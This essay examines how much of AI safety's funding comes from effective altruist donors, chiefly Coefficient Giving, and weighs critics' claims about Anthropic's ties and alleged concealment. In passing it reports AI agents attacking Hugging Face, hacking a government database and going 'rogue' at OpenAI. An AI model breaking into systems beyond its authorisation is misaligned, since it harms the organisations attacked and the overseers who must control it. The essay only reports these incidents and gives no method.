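The recent behaviour of the main donor, Coefficient Giving, fits this account. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" and urges other philanthropists to fund them too. A donor who wanted to control the field would have little reason to invite rivals. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the foundation says that most of the activities it considers useful have no significant project working on them, mainly because few promising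 people apply for funding. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and better-written specifications of how models should behave.

Redwood Research is an example of what early funding could do. It was one of the two main outside organisations OpenAI called in after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and still funds its work, with a current grant of $36 million according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. OpenAI could presumably have hired somebody else, but it would have had fewer people to choose from if every donor had waited until AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

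Neglect explains well how the concentration began, but it is less reassuring about the effects. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in New York, told eNCA that "without those pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously even today. He meant this as praise, but Sacks could quote it as an admission. The two men disagree about whether the pioneers were right, and the history of neglect does not show whether they were.

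The better rejoinder is that a dominant donor can choose which questions people study, even if researchers answer them honestly. Suppose a foundation pays a hundred researchers to look for ways an AI might escape human control, and nobody pays for research into what would stop it. Even if the researchers report only true findings, anyone who reads them all will get a one-sided view of the risk. Checking individual papers would not reveal the problem, which is that the other research was never done.

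Something similar happens inside AI safety, though the gaps are not always where outside critics would expect. An EA Forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, lists work that Open Philanthropy was not funding or not fully funding, including most research on "agent foundations". This is the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, long a speciality of Yudkowsky's institute. Some think tanks outside the United States also went without the foundation's money because they did not want to seem influenced by an American organisation. The post says that the foundation is "not infallible" and that some of the rejected projects may deserve money. Coefficient Giving has itself admitted that it was slow to fund technical safety research and would have liked other donors to make different bets.

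Greenwood (2026) makes the complaint through an analogy in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. Greenwood imagines a country that gives vast sums to new graduates and eccentric bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs, fly drones into people and end all life on earth. The country does not pay aviation experts to study drones hitting passenger jets or falling on people's heads. The analogy assumes that the exotic danger is absurd, which is the point in dispute, and the dogs are imaginary, whereas AI agents have hacked a government database. But Greenwood is right that whoever pays the researchers decides whether they study exotic dangers or familiar ones. AlgorithmWatch raises a similar concern in its *Position Paper*, that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while models already in use urgently need governing.

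### Giving money away

An investor hopes to get back more than they put in, whereas a donor to a university or nonprofit gets no share of any profit. Moskovitz and Tuna plan to spend their fortune rather than preserve it. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, writes that their foundation, Good Ventures, is approaching the rate of spending this requires. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and her colleagues remind themselves to "move faster to spend down our resources". She regretted being slow to act on lead poisoning.

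People who wanted to become richer would not behave like this, so the argument answers the crudest form of the charge, but it doesn't show that donors have nothing to gain. A donor to a safety nonprofit can also own shares in an AI company, and the size of that holding can't be inferred from the size of the gifts. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on two AI companies going public, which gives grantees their own reason to want those companies to prosper.

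A gift can also bring the donor influence rather than profit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, according to Scribner, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the foundation received no shares, but it gained a say in how one of the world's most important AI laboratories was run. Karnofsky wanted that influence to reduce the risks from AI. His good intentions would not reassure someone who distrusts effective altruists, since their influence over AI is the complaint.

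### Disagreement inside the field

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who went to her first effective altruism conference in 2017, thinks outsiders have mistaken a noisy faction for the whole. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) says most people she knows in AI safety work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. Many joined because they care about AI rather than because of effective altruism, and many would prefer not to be called "AI safety" either. She thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement, with its own training courses.

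The faction she means puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose arguments MacAskill found disappointing. Olvera suspects that many people in this wing privately think the risk is smaller and "convey certainty to spur action". She bases this on conversations, so it is not strong evidence, but it is awkward for a defender to accuse part of the field of exaggerating for effect while trying to show that the field is not a single campaign.

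People in the field also disagree about what to do. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI complains that others advised his group to campaign on "current issues" instead of extinction. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that this advice was wrong because ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. Connor Williams, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, rejects effective altruism altogether. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead.

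Anthropic builds some of the most powerful models in the world, and Yudkowsky thinks that nobody should. It would be hard to explain both positions as the work of a single campaign with one set of instructions. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told eNCA it was good that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, though it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

Some prominent people also decline the label, including Dario Amodei. An AFP report carried by eNCA describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. Such refusals are hard to interpret because the name has been an embarrassment since FTX failed, which gives former members and people who never belonged the same reason to reject it. Olvera's account is more persuasive, because newcomers who arrived through a course on AI have no membership to disown.

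Critics reply that this disagreement is superficial. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes" and writes in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) that the groups behind AI safety share no vision of the future except that "you should not be in control of it". Wang (2026) makes a more specific allegation in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges that effective altruists planned to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups.

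Advocacy groups do plan in this way, and some of these groups surely planned together. But a coalition can agree on one demand and little else. Sankar's summary also describes ControlAI poorly, because the group spends its time asking elected lawmakers to take control of AI from the companies.

A less conspiratorial version of the reply is harder to answer. People can argue fiercely about tactics while sharing an assumption they seldom examine, as members of a church or a political party often do. Nearly everyone in AI safety thinks that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. People who stop believing this tend to leave, and those who never believed it don't apply for the jobs. Disagreement among the people who remain is therefore weak evidence that the shared assumption is sound. If Transformer is right that researchers gave up some of academia's strengths when they built their own intellectual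 world, those strengths may include having colleagues who think the whole subject is a mistake.

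## How much of AI safety's money comes from effective altruism

Effective altruists provided most of the publicly reported philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, even though they gave more to global health. Donors and charities in the movement moved about $2 billion that year, around half of it to global health and at most 30% to AI. Few other philanthropists gave to AI safety, so the movement's money made up roughly nine-tenths of the reported total. The critics' claim that AI safety's philanthropic money comes mostly from effective altruism is therefore compatible with the defenders' claim that the movement's money goes mostly to health.

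### Coefficient Giving's figures, and why others differ

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

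Some of the new grants cover two or three years, including $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Safety organisations will therefore spend less than $1 billion of Coefficient's money in 2026, and their work is growing more slowly than the jump in commitments suggests.

Other estimates of Coefficient's AI giving in 2025 run from $157 million to about $500 million. They differ mostly because they count different things. The $157 million, from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), covers only the technical safety team, which had given $46 million the year before. The grants Coefficient has published under its AI fund and its fund for catastrophic risks in general add up to about $400 million. That total may include some grants unrelated to AI, and it leaves out any unpublished ones.

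The highest figures include spending on pandemics. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Coefficient's 2025 grants for "long-term and existential risk" at nearly $490 million, "overwhelmingly in AI safety". *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that about half of Coefficient's giving, or around $500 million, went to reducing catastrophic risks. Coefficient reports $65 million for biosecurity that year, which explains part of the gap between these figures and the $351 million. Some of the rest may be AI policy work, which Coefficient funds but does not mention in its description of the $351 million.

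Jacobin took its numbers from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects the grant data the main EA funders publish. The database showed about $840 million in grants from Coefficient in 2025, although the foundation says it directed more than $1 billion. Gaps like this have misled people inside the movement too. *Historical EA funding data*, a post on the EA Forum, first concluded that EA grantmaking had been falling steadily since 2022. Readers then pointed out missing grants, including perhaps half of Coefficient's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and the author withdrew the conclusion.

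The $351 million is the best figure for Coefficient's AI safety giving, because the foundation knows about its own unpublished grants. The $400 million is more useful for comparing Coefficient with other funders, whose totals are also based on public announcements and guesses.

### One foundation's share

To find out how much AI safety depends on Coefficient, one can divide its giving by the total for all the philanthropic funders whose giving is known or can reasonably be guessed. In August 2026 the estimates looked like this, in millions of dollars:

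| Funder | Source of the money, or type of organisation | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
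| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funds | Various donors | 19 | 23 |
| **Total** | | **554** | **1,793** |

The smaller funds are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Coefficient's share in 2025 was $400 million of $554 million, or 72%. If its own figure of $351 million replaced the $400 million, both in its share and in the total, the result would be 70%. For 2026, the same calculation gives $1,000 million of $1,793 million, or 56%.

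The table counts some dollars twice. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, for example, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund. These overlaps hardly matter, because the organisations are small. If the table left out Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Coefficient's share would still be 74% in 2025 and 57% in 2026.

The forecasts for 2026 are a bigger problem. The figure for Longview is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million for AI safety is a guess, based on the $130 million in grants it had announced by the summer and its plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. If it gave nothing to AI safety, Coefficient's share would be 65%, and if it gave $500 million, 49%. The amounts for the Tactical Opportunities Fund ($10 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($3 million)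 are also guesses, and are the same in both years, because neither fund has published its recent spending.

The table also covers only funders that people in AI safety know about and apply to. It leaves out, for example, a university that pays a professor to study how image classifiers fail, or a foundation that made a single AI safety grant from a general science budget. Some grantmakers inside the movement, such as the Navigation Fund, are missing too. The table is probably a good guide to who pays for the field's nonprofits, but it may overstate effective altruists' share of all charitable money for research that makes AI safer.

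### Which donors count as effective altruists

Coefficient's share leaves out other funders with ties to effective altruism. Longview and Macroscopic belong to what Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, calls the "effective giving ecosystem". The Long-Term Future Fund began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other three small funds have close ties to the same network, although a strict definition might exclude one or two of them.

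Tallinn, the Schmidts and the OpenAI Foundation are harder to classify. Most of the grants from Tallinn's fund go towards reducing existential risk from AI. But he came to the subject through Yudkowsky's circle and has his own priorities, including off-switches, speed limits and certificates for data centres. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife mainly support academic science, and their AI programme spends more on advancing the technology than on safety. The OpenAI Foundation gets its wealth from an AI company and also works on disease, economic change and support for communities.

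The next table starts with Coefficient and adds the others one group at a time.

| Donors counted as effective altruists | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving alone | 72% | 56% |
| Also Longview, Macroscopic and the four smaller funds | 92% | 82% |
| Also Tallinn's fund and Lightcone Commons | 98% | 85% |
| Also Schmidt Sciences | 100% | 86% |
| Also the OpenAI Foundation | 100% | 100% |

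Whether Tallinn counts as an effective altruist changes the effective altruist share by six percentage points in 2025 and three in 2026, and the Schmidts' classification changes it even less. Only the OpenAI Foundation's classification would change the share much, and calling it effective altruist would be hard to justify. It does have some links to Coefficient. Smith reports that it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, and that the two funders' causes overlap.

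The share depends almost entirely on whether Coefficient counts as an EA donor. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the EA label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. Counting only donors who embrace the label, and so excluding Coefficient, would cut the 2025 share from 92% to 20%. That exclusion would be strange, since Berger also said that using reason and evidence to help others is "pretty core" to Coefficient's work and that it funds much of the movement's infrastructure. But donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied more than $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025, across all causes, and some of them may have no interest in effective altruism.

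### Adding companies and governments

AI companies and governments also fund safety work, and counting their spending makes effective altruists' share much smaller. The exact share is uncertain because companies do not publish what they spend on safety.

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page that models the field's finances, estimates that in 2025 the leading companies spent $400–700 million on internal safety work, governments $100–200 million and universities $50–100 million. These estimates are weak. The same page puts philanthropy at $150–250 million, less than Coefficient alone committed that year. Replacing that figure with the $554 million from the funders' table gives a total of $1.1–1.55 billion. Effective altruists' share falls from 92% of the money in the funders' table to 33–46% of this total, and Coefficient's from 72% to 26–36%.

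Other evidence on the companies is indirect. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". If there were 300 of them and each cost an employer $1.5 million a year, the total would be $450 million before computing costs, which is within the wiki's range. The $1.5 million is an assumption, though Berger's letter says that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to sort the companies' publications by title. This measures what companies choose to publish, which is a poor guide to spending because a paper can cost a few thousand dollars or several million.

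Deciding what counts as safety is just as hard. The wiki includes training models on human feedback, which makes harmful answers less likely but also makes the models better products. Jacobin argues that much technical safety research has improved performance in this way. Someone who accepts that argument should exclude a large part of the companies' spending from the total, which would push effective altruists' share back up.

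Jacobin also writes that hardly any problem has ever been "less economically neglected" than AI safety, citing Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion. This confuses investment in AI with spending on its safety. Investors value Anthropic for what it may earn, and Olson's point was that safety staff account for a tiny part of such companies' spending.

Figures for government funding are firmer but cover several years. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that catalogues the field's history, lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada and about $20 million each from Australia and the US National Science Foundation. Together these come to $309 million, about 40% of the itemised grants in the catalogue.

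The post concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the catalogue misses too much philanthropy to show this. It contains only $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient committed in 2025 alone. Governments have still become important funders.

The right total depends on the claim. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are mainly interested in groups that warn the public and advise lawmakers. These are mostly nonprofits, so the relevant total is philanthropic funding, which effective altruists dominate. For the broader claim that AI safety as a whole depends on EA money, the total must also include spending on the companies' researchers and the government institutes, and EA's share of it is probably below half.

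### The critics' totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimates have grown quickly. In November 2025 she estimated that a small circle of donors had given more than $1 billion. Fortune (2025) named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The sum is believable for several very rich people giving over about a decade.

Her later total of $2.879 billion is harder to interpret, because it mixes past grants with transfers between organisations and projections of future spending. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes $8 million of it to a laboratory, counting both payments turns $10 million into $18 million. The projected spending may also never happen, because plans can change.

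Her total of $2.879 billion is not absurd. The funders in the table gave $554 million in 2025 and expected to give $1,793 million in 2026, or $2.35 billion over the two years. But three-quarters of that was a forecast for a year that had not finished, and much of the money pays for technical research that few voters will ever hear about. It is therefore a mistake to describe her total as money already spent, or as money spent only on frightening the public.

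The Bull Moose Project's total, in *The $43 Billion Machine*, is fifteen times as large but much less useful. It adds $5.9 billion that donors have already given to $37.8 billion that they have promised. Coefficient's grants, including those for malaria, farm animals and housing, account for $3.9 billion of the money already given. Most of the rest is other donors' giving, including political donations by people such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, whose inclusion has little to do with AI safety.

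The promised money is an even poorer measure of AI safety funding. Bull Moose Project attributes it to Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away most of their wealth. The founders have not said that all of the money will go to AI safety, and the amount depends on the price of their shares.

In the same press release, the group says that effective altruist organisations have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". In its own report, the group puts the donors' political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of that. The larger figure is correct only if charitable spending, such as on bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, counts as support for left-wing causes. The $3.9 billion figure, however, understates Coefficient's overall giving, which Smith reports is $7 billion so far.

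Pixel Envy points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which has ties to Trump's political operation. Those connections may explain why the group wanted a large number, but the number would be just as misleading from a neutral source.

### How much EA money goes to AI

When Zachary Robinson told the news agency AFP that global health gets much more money than AI, in the article that eNCA carried, he said this had been so for many years, although AI safety now gets "the most emphasis". Moore's estimates for 2025, which he made with help from the AI model Claude, mostly bear him out:

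| Source of the money | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Coefficient Giving | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| GiveWell | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The rest went to climate change and to work that is hard to classify. Catastrophic risks include pandemics as well as AI, so AI's share of the total was below 30%. It was smaller in 2024, when all catastrophic risks received about 20%.

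Robinson's claim does not hold for Coefficient, the movement's largest donor. Jacobin uses Coefficient's grants to argue that AI has come to dominate effective altruism, and compares the $490 million for long-term risks with about $150 million for global health and development. This overstates the gap, because Moore's 35% implies that health received about $350 million. The two health figures may differ partly because Coefficient lists grants recommended by GiveWell under a separate fund, and partly because the database lacks some grants. Catastrophic risks still received more than health on either count.

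Jacobin also uses Coefficient to measure the whole movement, which leaves out GiveWell. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and Moore says all of it was for global health. Some of that money came from Coefficient, so the two organisations' totals overlap. But most of GiveWell's other donors give because they want to help people in poor countries now, and leaving them out makes the movement look more interested in AI than it is.

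The balance shifted again in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. This nearly doubled what it had committed to them over the previous decade. It then made its largest grant ever, $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell added $64 million. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new research organisation called Resolution.

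Coefficient therefore expects to commit about $1 billion to AI safety and at least as much to global health in 2026. The totals for the whole movement are close. The effective altruist funders in the table expected to give nearly $1.5 billion to AI safety. GiveWell expects its grants, including those that Coefficient pays for, to approach or exceed $1 billion. Smaller donors will add around $200 million if they give as much to health as they did in 2025, and Coefficient's health grants outside GiveWell will add more. Robinson was right about earlier years, but "much more" is hard to defend for the year he said it.

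Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) also describes the new money for health as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". The foundation is spending early because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to have more to give later, though it warns that this money may never arrive. *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) adds that Coefficient Giving wants global health to depend less on any single funder, itself included. Global health already has the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, while AI safety has no independent donor of comparable size, though the OpenAI Foundation could become one.

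## Whether the connection is being hidden

The two best places to look for evidence that effective altruists are hiding their part in AI safety are a funder's change of name and remarks by two people at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November. Anyone who already thought AI safety was effective altruism in disguise could now cite the rebranding of the field's main funder. Earlier that year, two people at Anthropic had told Wired that effective altruism had little to do with them or their company, although one of them was married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

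### Why Open Philanthropy changed its name

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving partly because people confused it with other organisations. Some journalists came to meetings believing it belonged to OpenAI, and some grant applicants thought it was George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The larger reason was that it had begun to give away other donors' money. For most of its history, its staff had worked almost entirely for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) its communications director explains that many outsiders still thought the two were the same. The "co" in the new name refers to collaboration with other donors, and "efficient" to getting the most from each dollar.

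The figures support this explanation. In the essay announcing the change (Coefficient Giving, 2025), Berger wrote that the organization had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice as much by November 2025. It had also built a team of ten to work with these donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the new name marked its change to "an explicitly multidonor organization".

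The new name can't have been a response to Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", although both came out in the same month. The foundation's communications director began reviewing its image in the summer of 2024, its leaders debated a new name the following February, and the staff saw the result in October. The review could still have been a delayed response to the collapse of FTX. Neither the director's account nor Berger's essay contains the words "effective altruism", even though Berger explains the movement's test of importance, neglectedness and tractability at some length.

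But a new name was a poor way to escape the association, since the earlier names, "GiveWell Labs" and "Open Philanthropy", did not mention effective altruism either. A Vox interview with Berger from the day of the announcement, which appears in QOSHE's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), still describes the foundation as "inescapably associated" with the movement.

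Coefficient kept its method of choosing causes, its partnership with Good Ventures and the team that makes its AI grants. On the day of the change, it told effective altruists that its relationship with them would continue and that it would still fund groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. Berger also wrote in his essay, "We jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security," and dated this to 2015. That is about as strong a version of the claim about funding as Weiss-Blatt could have made, and a foundation that wanted to hide its part in the field would not have published it.

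The changes to its record-keeping are more troubling. Coefficient turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join, and it names those donors only if they agree. Each fund now lists its own featured grants, replacing one central database. Readers trying to find out who pays for AI safety may therefore find some donors missing and the grants harder to add up. The foundation had already become less open as it grew. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but its staff came to feel that the word "open" no longer suited it.

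Large AI grants can still be found, however. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* found a $36,566,000 award to Redwood Research in the grant records, under the technical AI safety programme. Coefficient made that grant in the month it changed its name.

Berger told Smith that the label had "baggage" and had taken "a lot of reputational hits", and that no community had a monopoly on doing good well. This is fairly direct evidence that he would rather not use the label. But in the same answer he volunteered that Coefficient funds the movement's infrastructure, which someone hiding the connection would have left out.

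### The argument over leaving the label

Many people besides Berger have become wary of the name "effective altruism". Since FTX failed, people who used to accept the label often call themselves "EA adjacent" or just say they work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours, which once helped readers choose between causes, now focuses on AI, and some university groups that taught effective altruism have become AI safety groups.

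Members of the movement disagree about whether this is good. Those in favour say that a field which needs engineers, officials and politicians of every kind can't ask them all to take up a moral philosophy first, and that nobody has a duty to say where they got an idea. Other members fear that people who moderate their message to gain influence will forget what they wanted the influence for. They complain that some newcomers read about discrimination, copyright and lost privacy in an introductory course on AI safety, and finish it without noticing that anybody is worried about extinction.

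This complaint partly supports the critics, because some organisers seem to hope that recruits will learn about the larger fears once they have a job in the field. That resembles the "credibility bridge" Gleiberman described, with present-day harms from AI in place of malaria nets. But if recruits never learn about those fears, AI safety is becoming something different from effective altruism. Some members worry about this, which they would have no reason to do if only the name had changed.

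They also disagree about why people drop the label. The EA Forum post *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* argues that the collapse of FTX shocked effective altruists so badly that they now overestimate how much outsiders hold it against them. Several people who replied gave other explanations. One, who had stepped back before FTX failed after feeling let down by the movement's leaders, compared using the label to calling yourself a Christian among people who have only heard of Mormons, which is accurate but misleading. Another thought the obvious reason was that more effective altruists are now close to power, which brings "tactical incentives to avoid saying what you actually think".

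Some of the reluctance to use the label began before the scandal. One person who replied said that many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes avoided the label before 2020 because they thought of effective altruism as a question rather than an identity. Another wasn't sure whether they avoided it to protect their job prospects, to be more persuasive about AI or to keep away from a group that had lost status, and suspected themselves of choosing the most flattering explanation. If people can't be sure of their own reasons, outsiders should be careful about inferring a plan to hide the connection from the fact that many of them stopped using the label.

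### Anthropic's statements and its record

The best evidence of concealment comes from Anthropic. In Wired's 2025 article, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with "that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early and helps shape the character of the company's AI model, Claude, said she had met effective altruists there but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

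An EA Forum post from March 2025, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, set these remarks beside the company's history. A year later Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* added more. Between them they document these ties:

| Person or group | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge; wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog; advised Open Philanthropy while sharing a house with Karnofsky |
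| Daniela Amodei, president | Married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 |
| Amanda Askell, early employee | 67th person to sign the pledge; formerly married to MacAskill |
| Jack Clark, co-founder | Signed the pledge |
| Ben Mann, co-founder | Published "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist" in 2019 |
| Early investors | Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried |
| Trustees in March 2025 | The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell and the head of a charity that GiveWell has long funded |

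The trustees belong to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company. They and the investors are the most important entries because they concern who owns and oversees Anthropic, rather than what somebody believed as a young graduate. But one of the three trustees, Kanika Bahl, is a doubtful case. She runs the charity Evidence Action and worked in global health before effective altruism existed, and taking GiveWell's money does not make her a member of the movement.

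The Forum post accepts that the Amodeis are free to decline the label, but objects that Daniela Amodei and Askell made a strong connection seem weak. It argues that people who are evasive about something so easy to check may be less honest when more is at stake. It suggests that the two could simply have said that many people at Anthropic "are motivated by EA principles".

The post drew nearly ninety comments. One defender, Lorenzo Buonanno, pointed out that the pledges were more than ten years old and that effective altruism was a very different community then. He thought the two women honestly meant that they did not belong to the present one. He also pointed out that the whole dispute was about two quotations totalling 44 words. Another commenter objected that the post did not show a pattern of dishonesty, since people often express themselves badly in interviews. A company also has ordinary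 reasons not to declare allegiance to a movement, whatever its staff believe.

The post's author replied that a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic would imagine a company like Google, where one might run into an effective altruist in the cafeteria. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knew many colleagues who did too, largely agreed. The employee called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee thought the passage in Wired, on its own, gave "a pretty misleading picture", but added that it is hard for anyone to look good when a journalist is searching their past statements for hypocrisy.

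Another reply quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, which described both Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky as "excited about effective altruism" and went on to define it. Several people thought it unfair to use a wedding page against anybody, but it is relevant because it describes her own interest as well as her husband's. Without it, her answer would be easier to defend, since being married to an expert doesn't make a person one. She may well have lost her enthusiasm in the eight years between the page and the interview, but she would still know what effective altruism is, and she answered as if she had only heard of it.

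Askell's remark is easier to defend, because it depends on what counts as a theme. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. But they were a small part of Anthropic's staff, and three were recruiters, who may have gone to hire.

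Curi and Caputo contrast the White House memo with Dario Amodei's denials that he is a member of the movement. Effective altruism has no membership roll, so he can have signed its best-known pledge and still be telling the truth. His denials would mislead only people who took them to mean that the company he runs has no important ties to effective altruists.

The Wired reporter mentioned both marriages right beside the quotations, so readers learned about the ties, whatever the two women intended.

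### Concealment, a change of mind or a bad name

People might play down a link to effective altruism because they want to hide it, because they no longer believe in the movement, or because its name has become an embarrassment. Each explanation leads us to expect something different:

| Explanation | Public grant lists | Funding | What people call themselves in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Grants disappear or become hard to trace | Continues by less visible routes | Effective altruists, though they deny it in public |
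| Change of belief | Remain accurate | Moves away from the movement's groups and causes | No longer effective altruists |
| Avoidance of a damaged name | Remain accurate but seldom use the name | Continues openly | Often still effective altruists, who admit the link when asked |

The grant lists mostly suggest avoidance rather than concealment. Coefficient still publishes large AI grants and describes them as work on AI safety. Some of its grantees also disclose the funding. Transformer, for example, disclosed in its article on Anthropic's ties to effective altruism that Coefficient is its main funder. The unnamed donors and the lack of a central database are some evidence of concealment, as is the large gap between the 2025 grants that outsiders could find and the total that Coefficient says it directed. But late publication would leave the same gap, and it would make little sense to hide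 the money while announcing the total.

Coefficient's continued funding rules out a change of belief. The funder still chooses causes in the same way, still funds the movement's institutions and is giving more to AI safety than ever. It has also said all this in public, which is hard to reconcile with hiding the connection.

The most awkward evidence for the defenders is what people call themselves in private. Some people who are active on the EA Forum describe themselves as "adjacent" in other company, which either concealment or avoidance would explain. Their answers to a direct question should distinguish the two. Berger and the Anthropic employee on the Forum acknowledged the link, but Daniela Amodei did not when she had the chance. Askell displays her pledge on her own website, which would be strange if she were hiding her past.

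Some people have surely changed their minds. Many effective altruists doubt that anyone should be trying to build AGI, and Anthropic is trying to build it, so people there seriously disagree with part of the movement. Some of the company's fiercest opponents are effective altruists. But a change of belief doesn't explain well why so many people became "adjacent" after November 2022 while keeping the same jobs and working on the same problems. It is unlikely that they all found fault with the movement's ideas just when its most famous donor turned out to be a fraud.

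The wish to avoid a damaged name therefore explains most of the evidence, but avoiding it is not always innocent. Someone who drops the name because it would make listeners trust the argument less is withholding something they would want to know. This matters little when an engineer leaves effective altruism out of a biography, but it matters more when someone who depends on Coefficient's money advises a legislator who may not know that Coefficient is connected to the movement.

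## Whether donors steer the groups they fund

An adviser's failure to disclose Coefficient's funding matters most if the money affects the advice. A foundation can usually influence its grantees without telling them what to say. It can choose people who already agree with it, attach conditions to its grants, rely on grantees' hopes of another grant, or pay for staff who work inside government.

### Four kinds of influence and their traces

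When a donor selects people who already agree with it, grantees don't have to say anything they don't believe. A critic could detect this selection by checking whether applicants who shared the foundation's views were funded more often than applicants of similar ability who didn't. Foundations rarely publish their rejections, though, so outsiders can usually check only whether grantees held their opinions before they were funded.

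Conditions are easier to prove, because they should appear in the grant agreement, though most agreements are private. A donor might restrict the money to one project, which is normal, or demand to approve drafts, which would be alarming.

Self-censorship leaves almost no written record, because a researcher who cuts a paragraph to protect next year's budget may never tell anyone. The best evidence would be an anonymous survey of grantees, or a change in what people say once they no longer need the donor's money.

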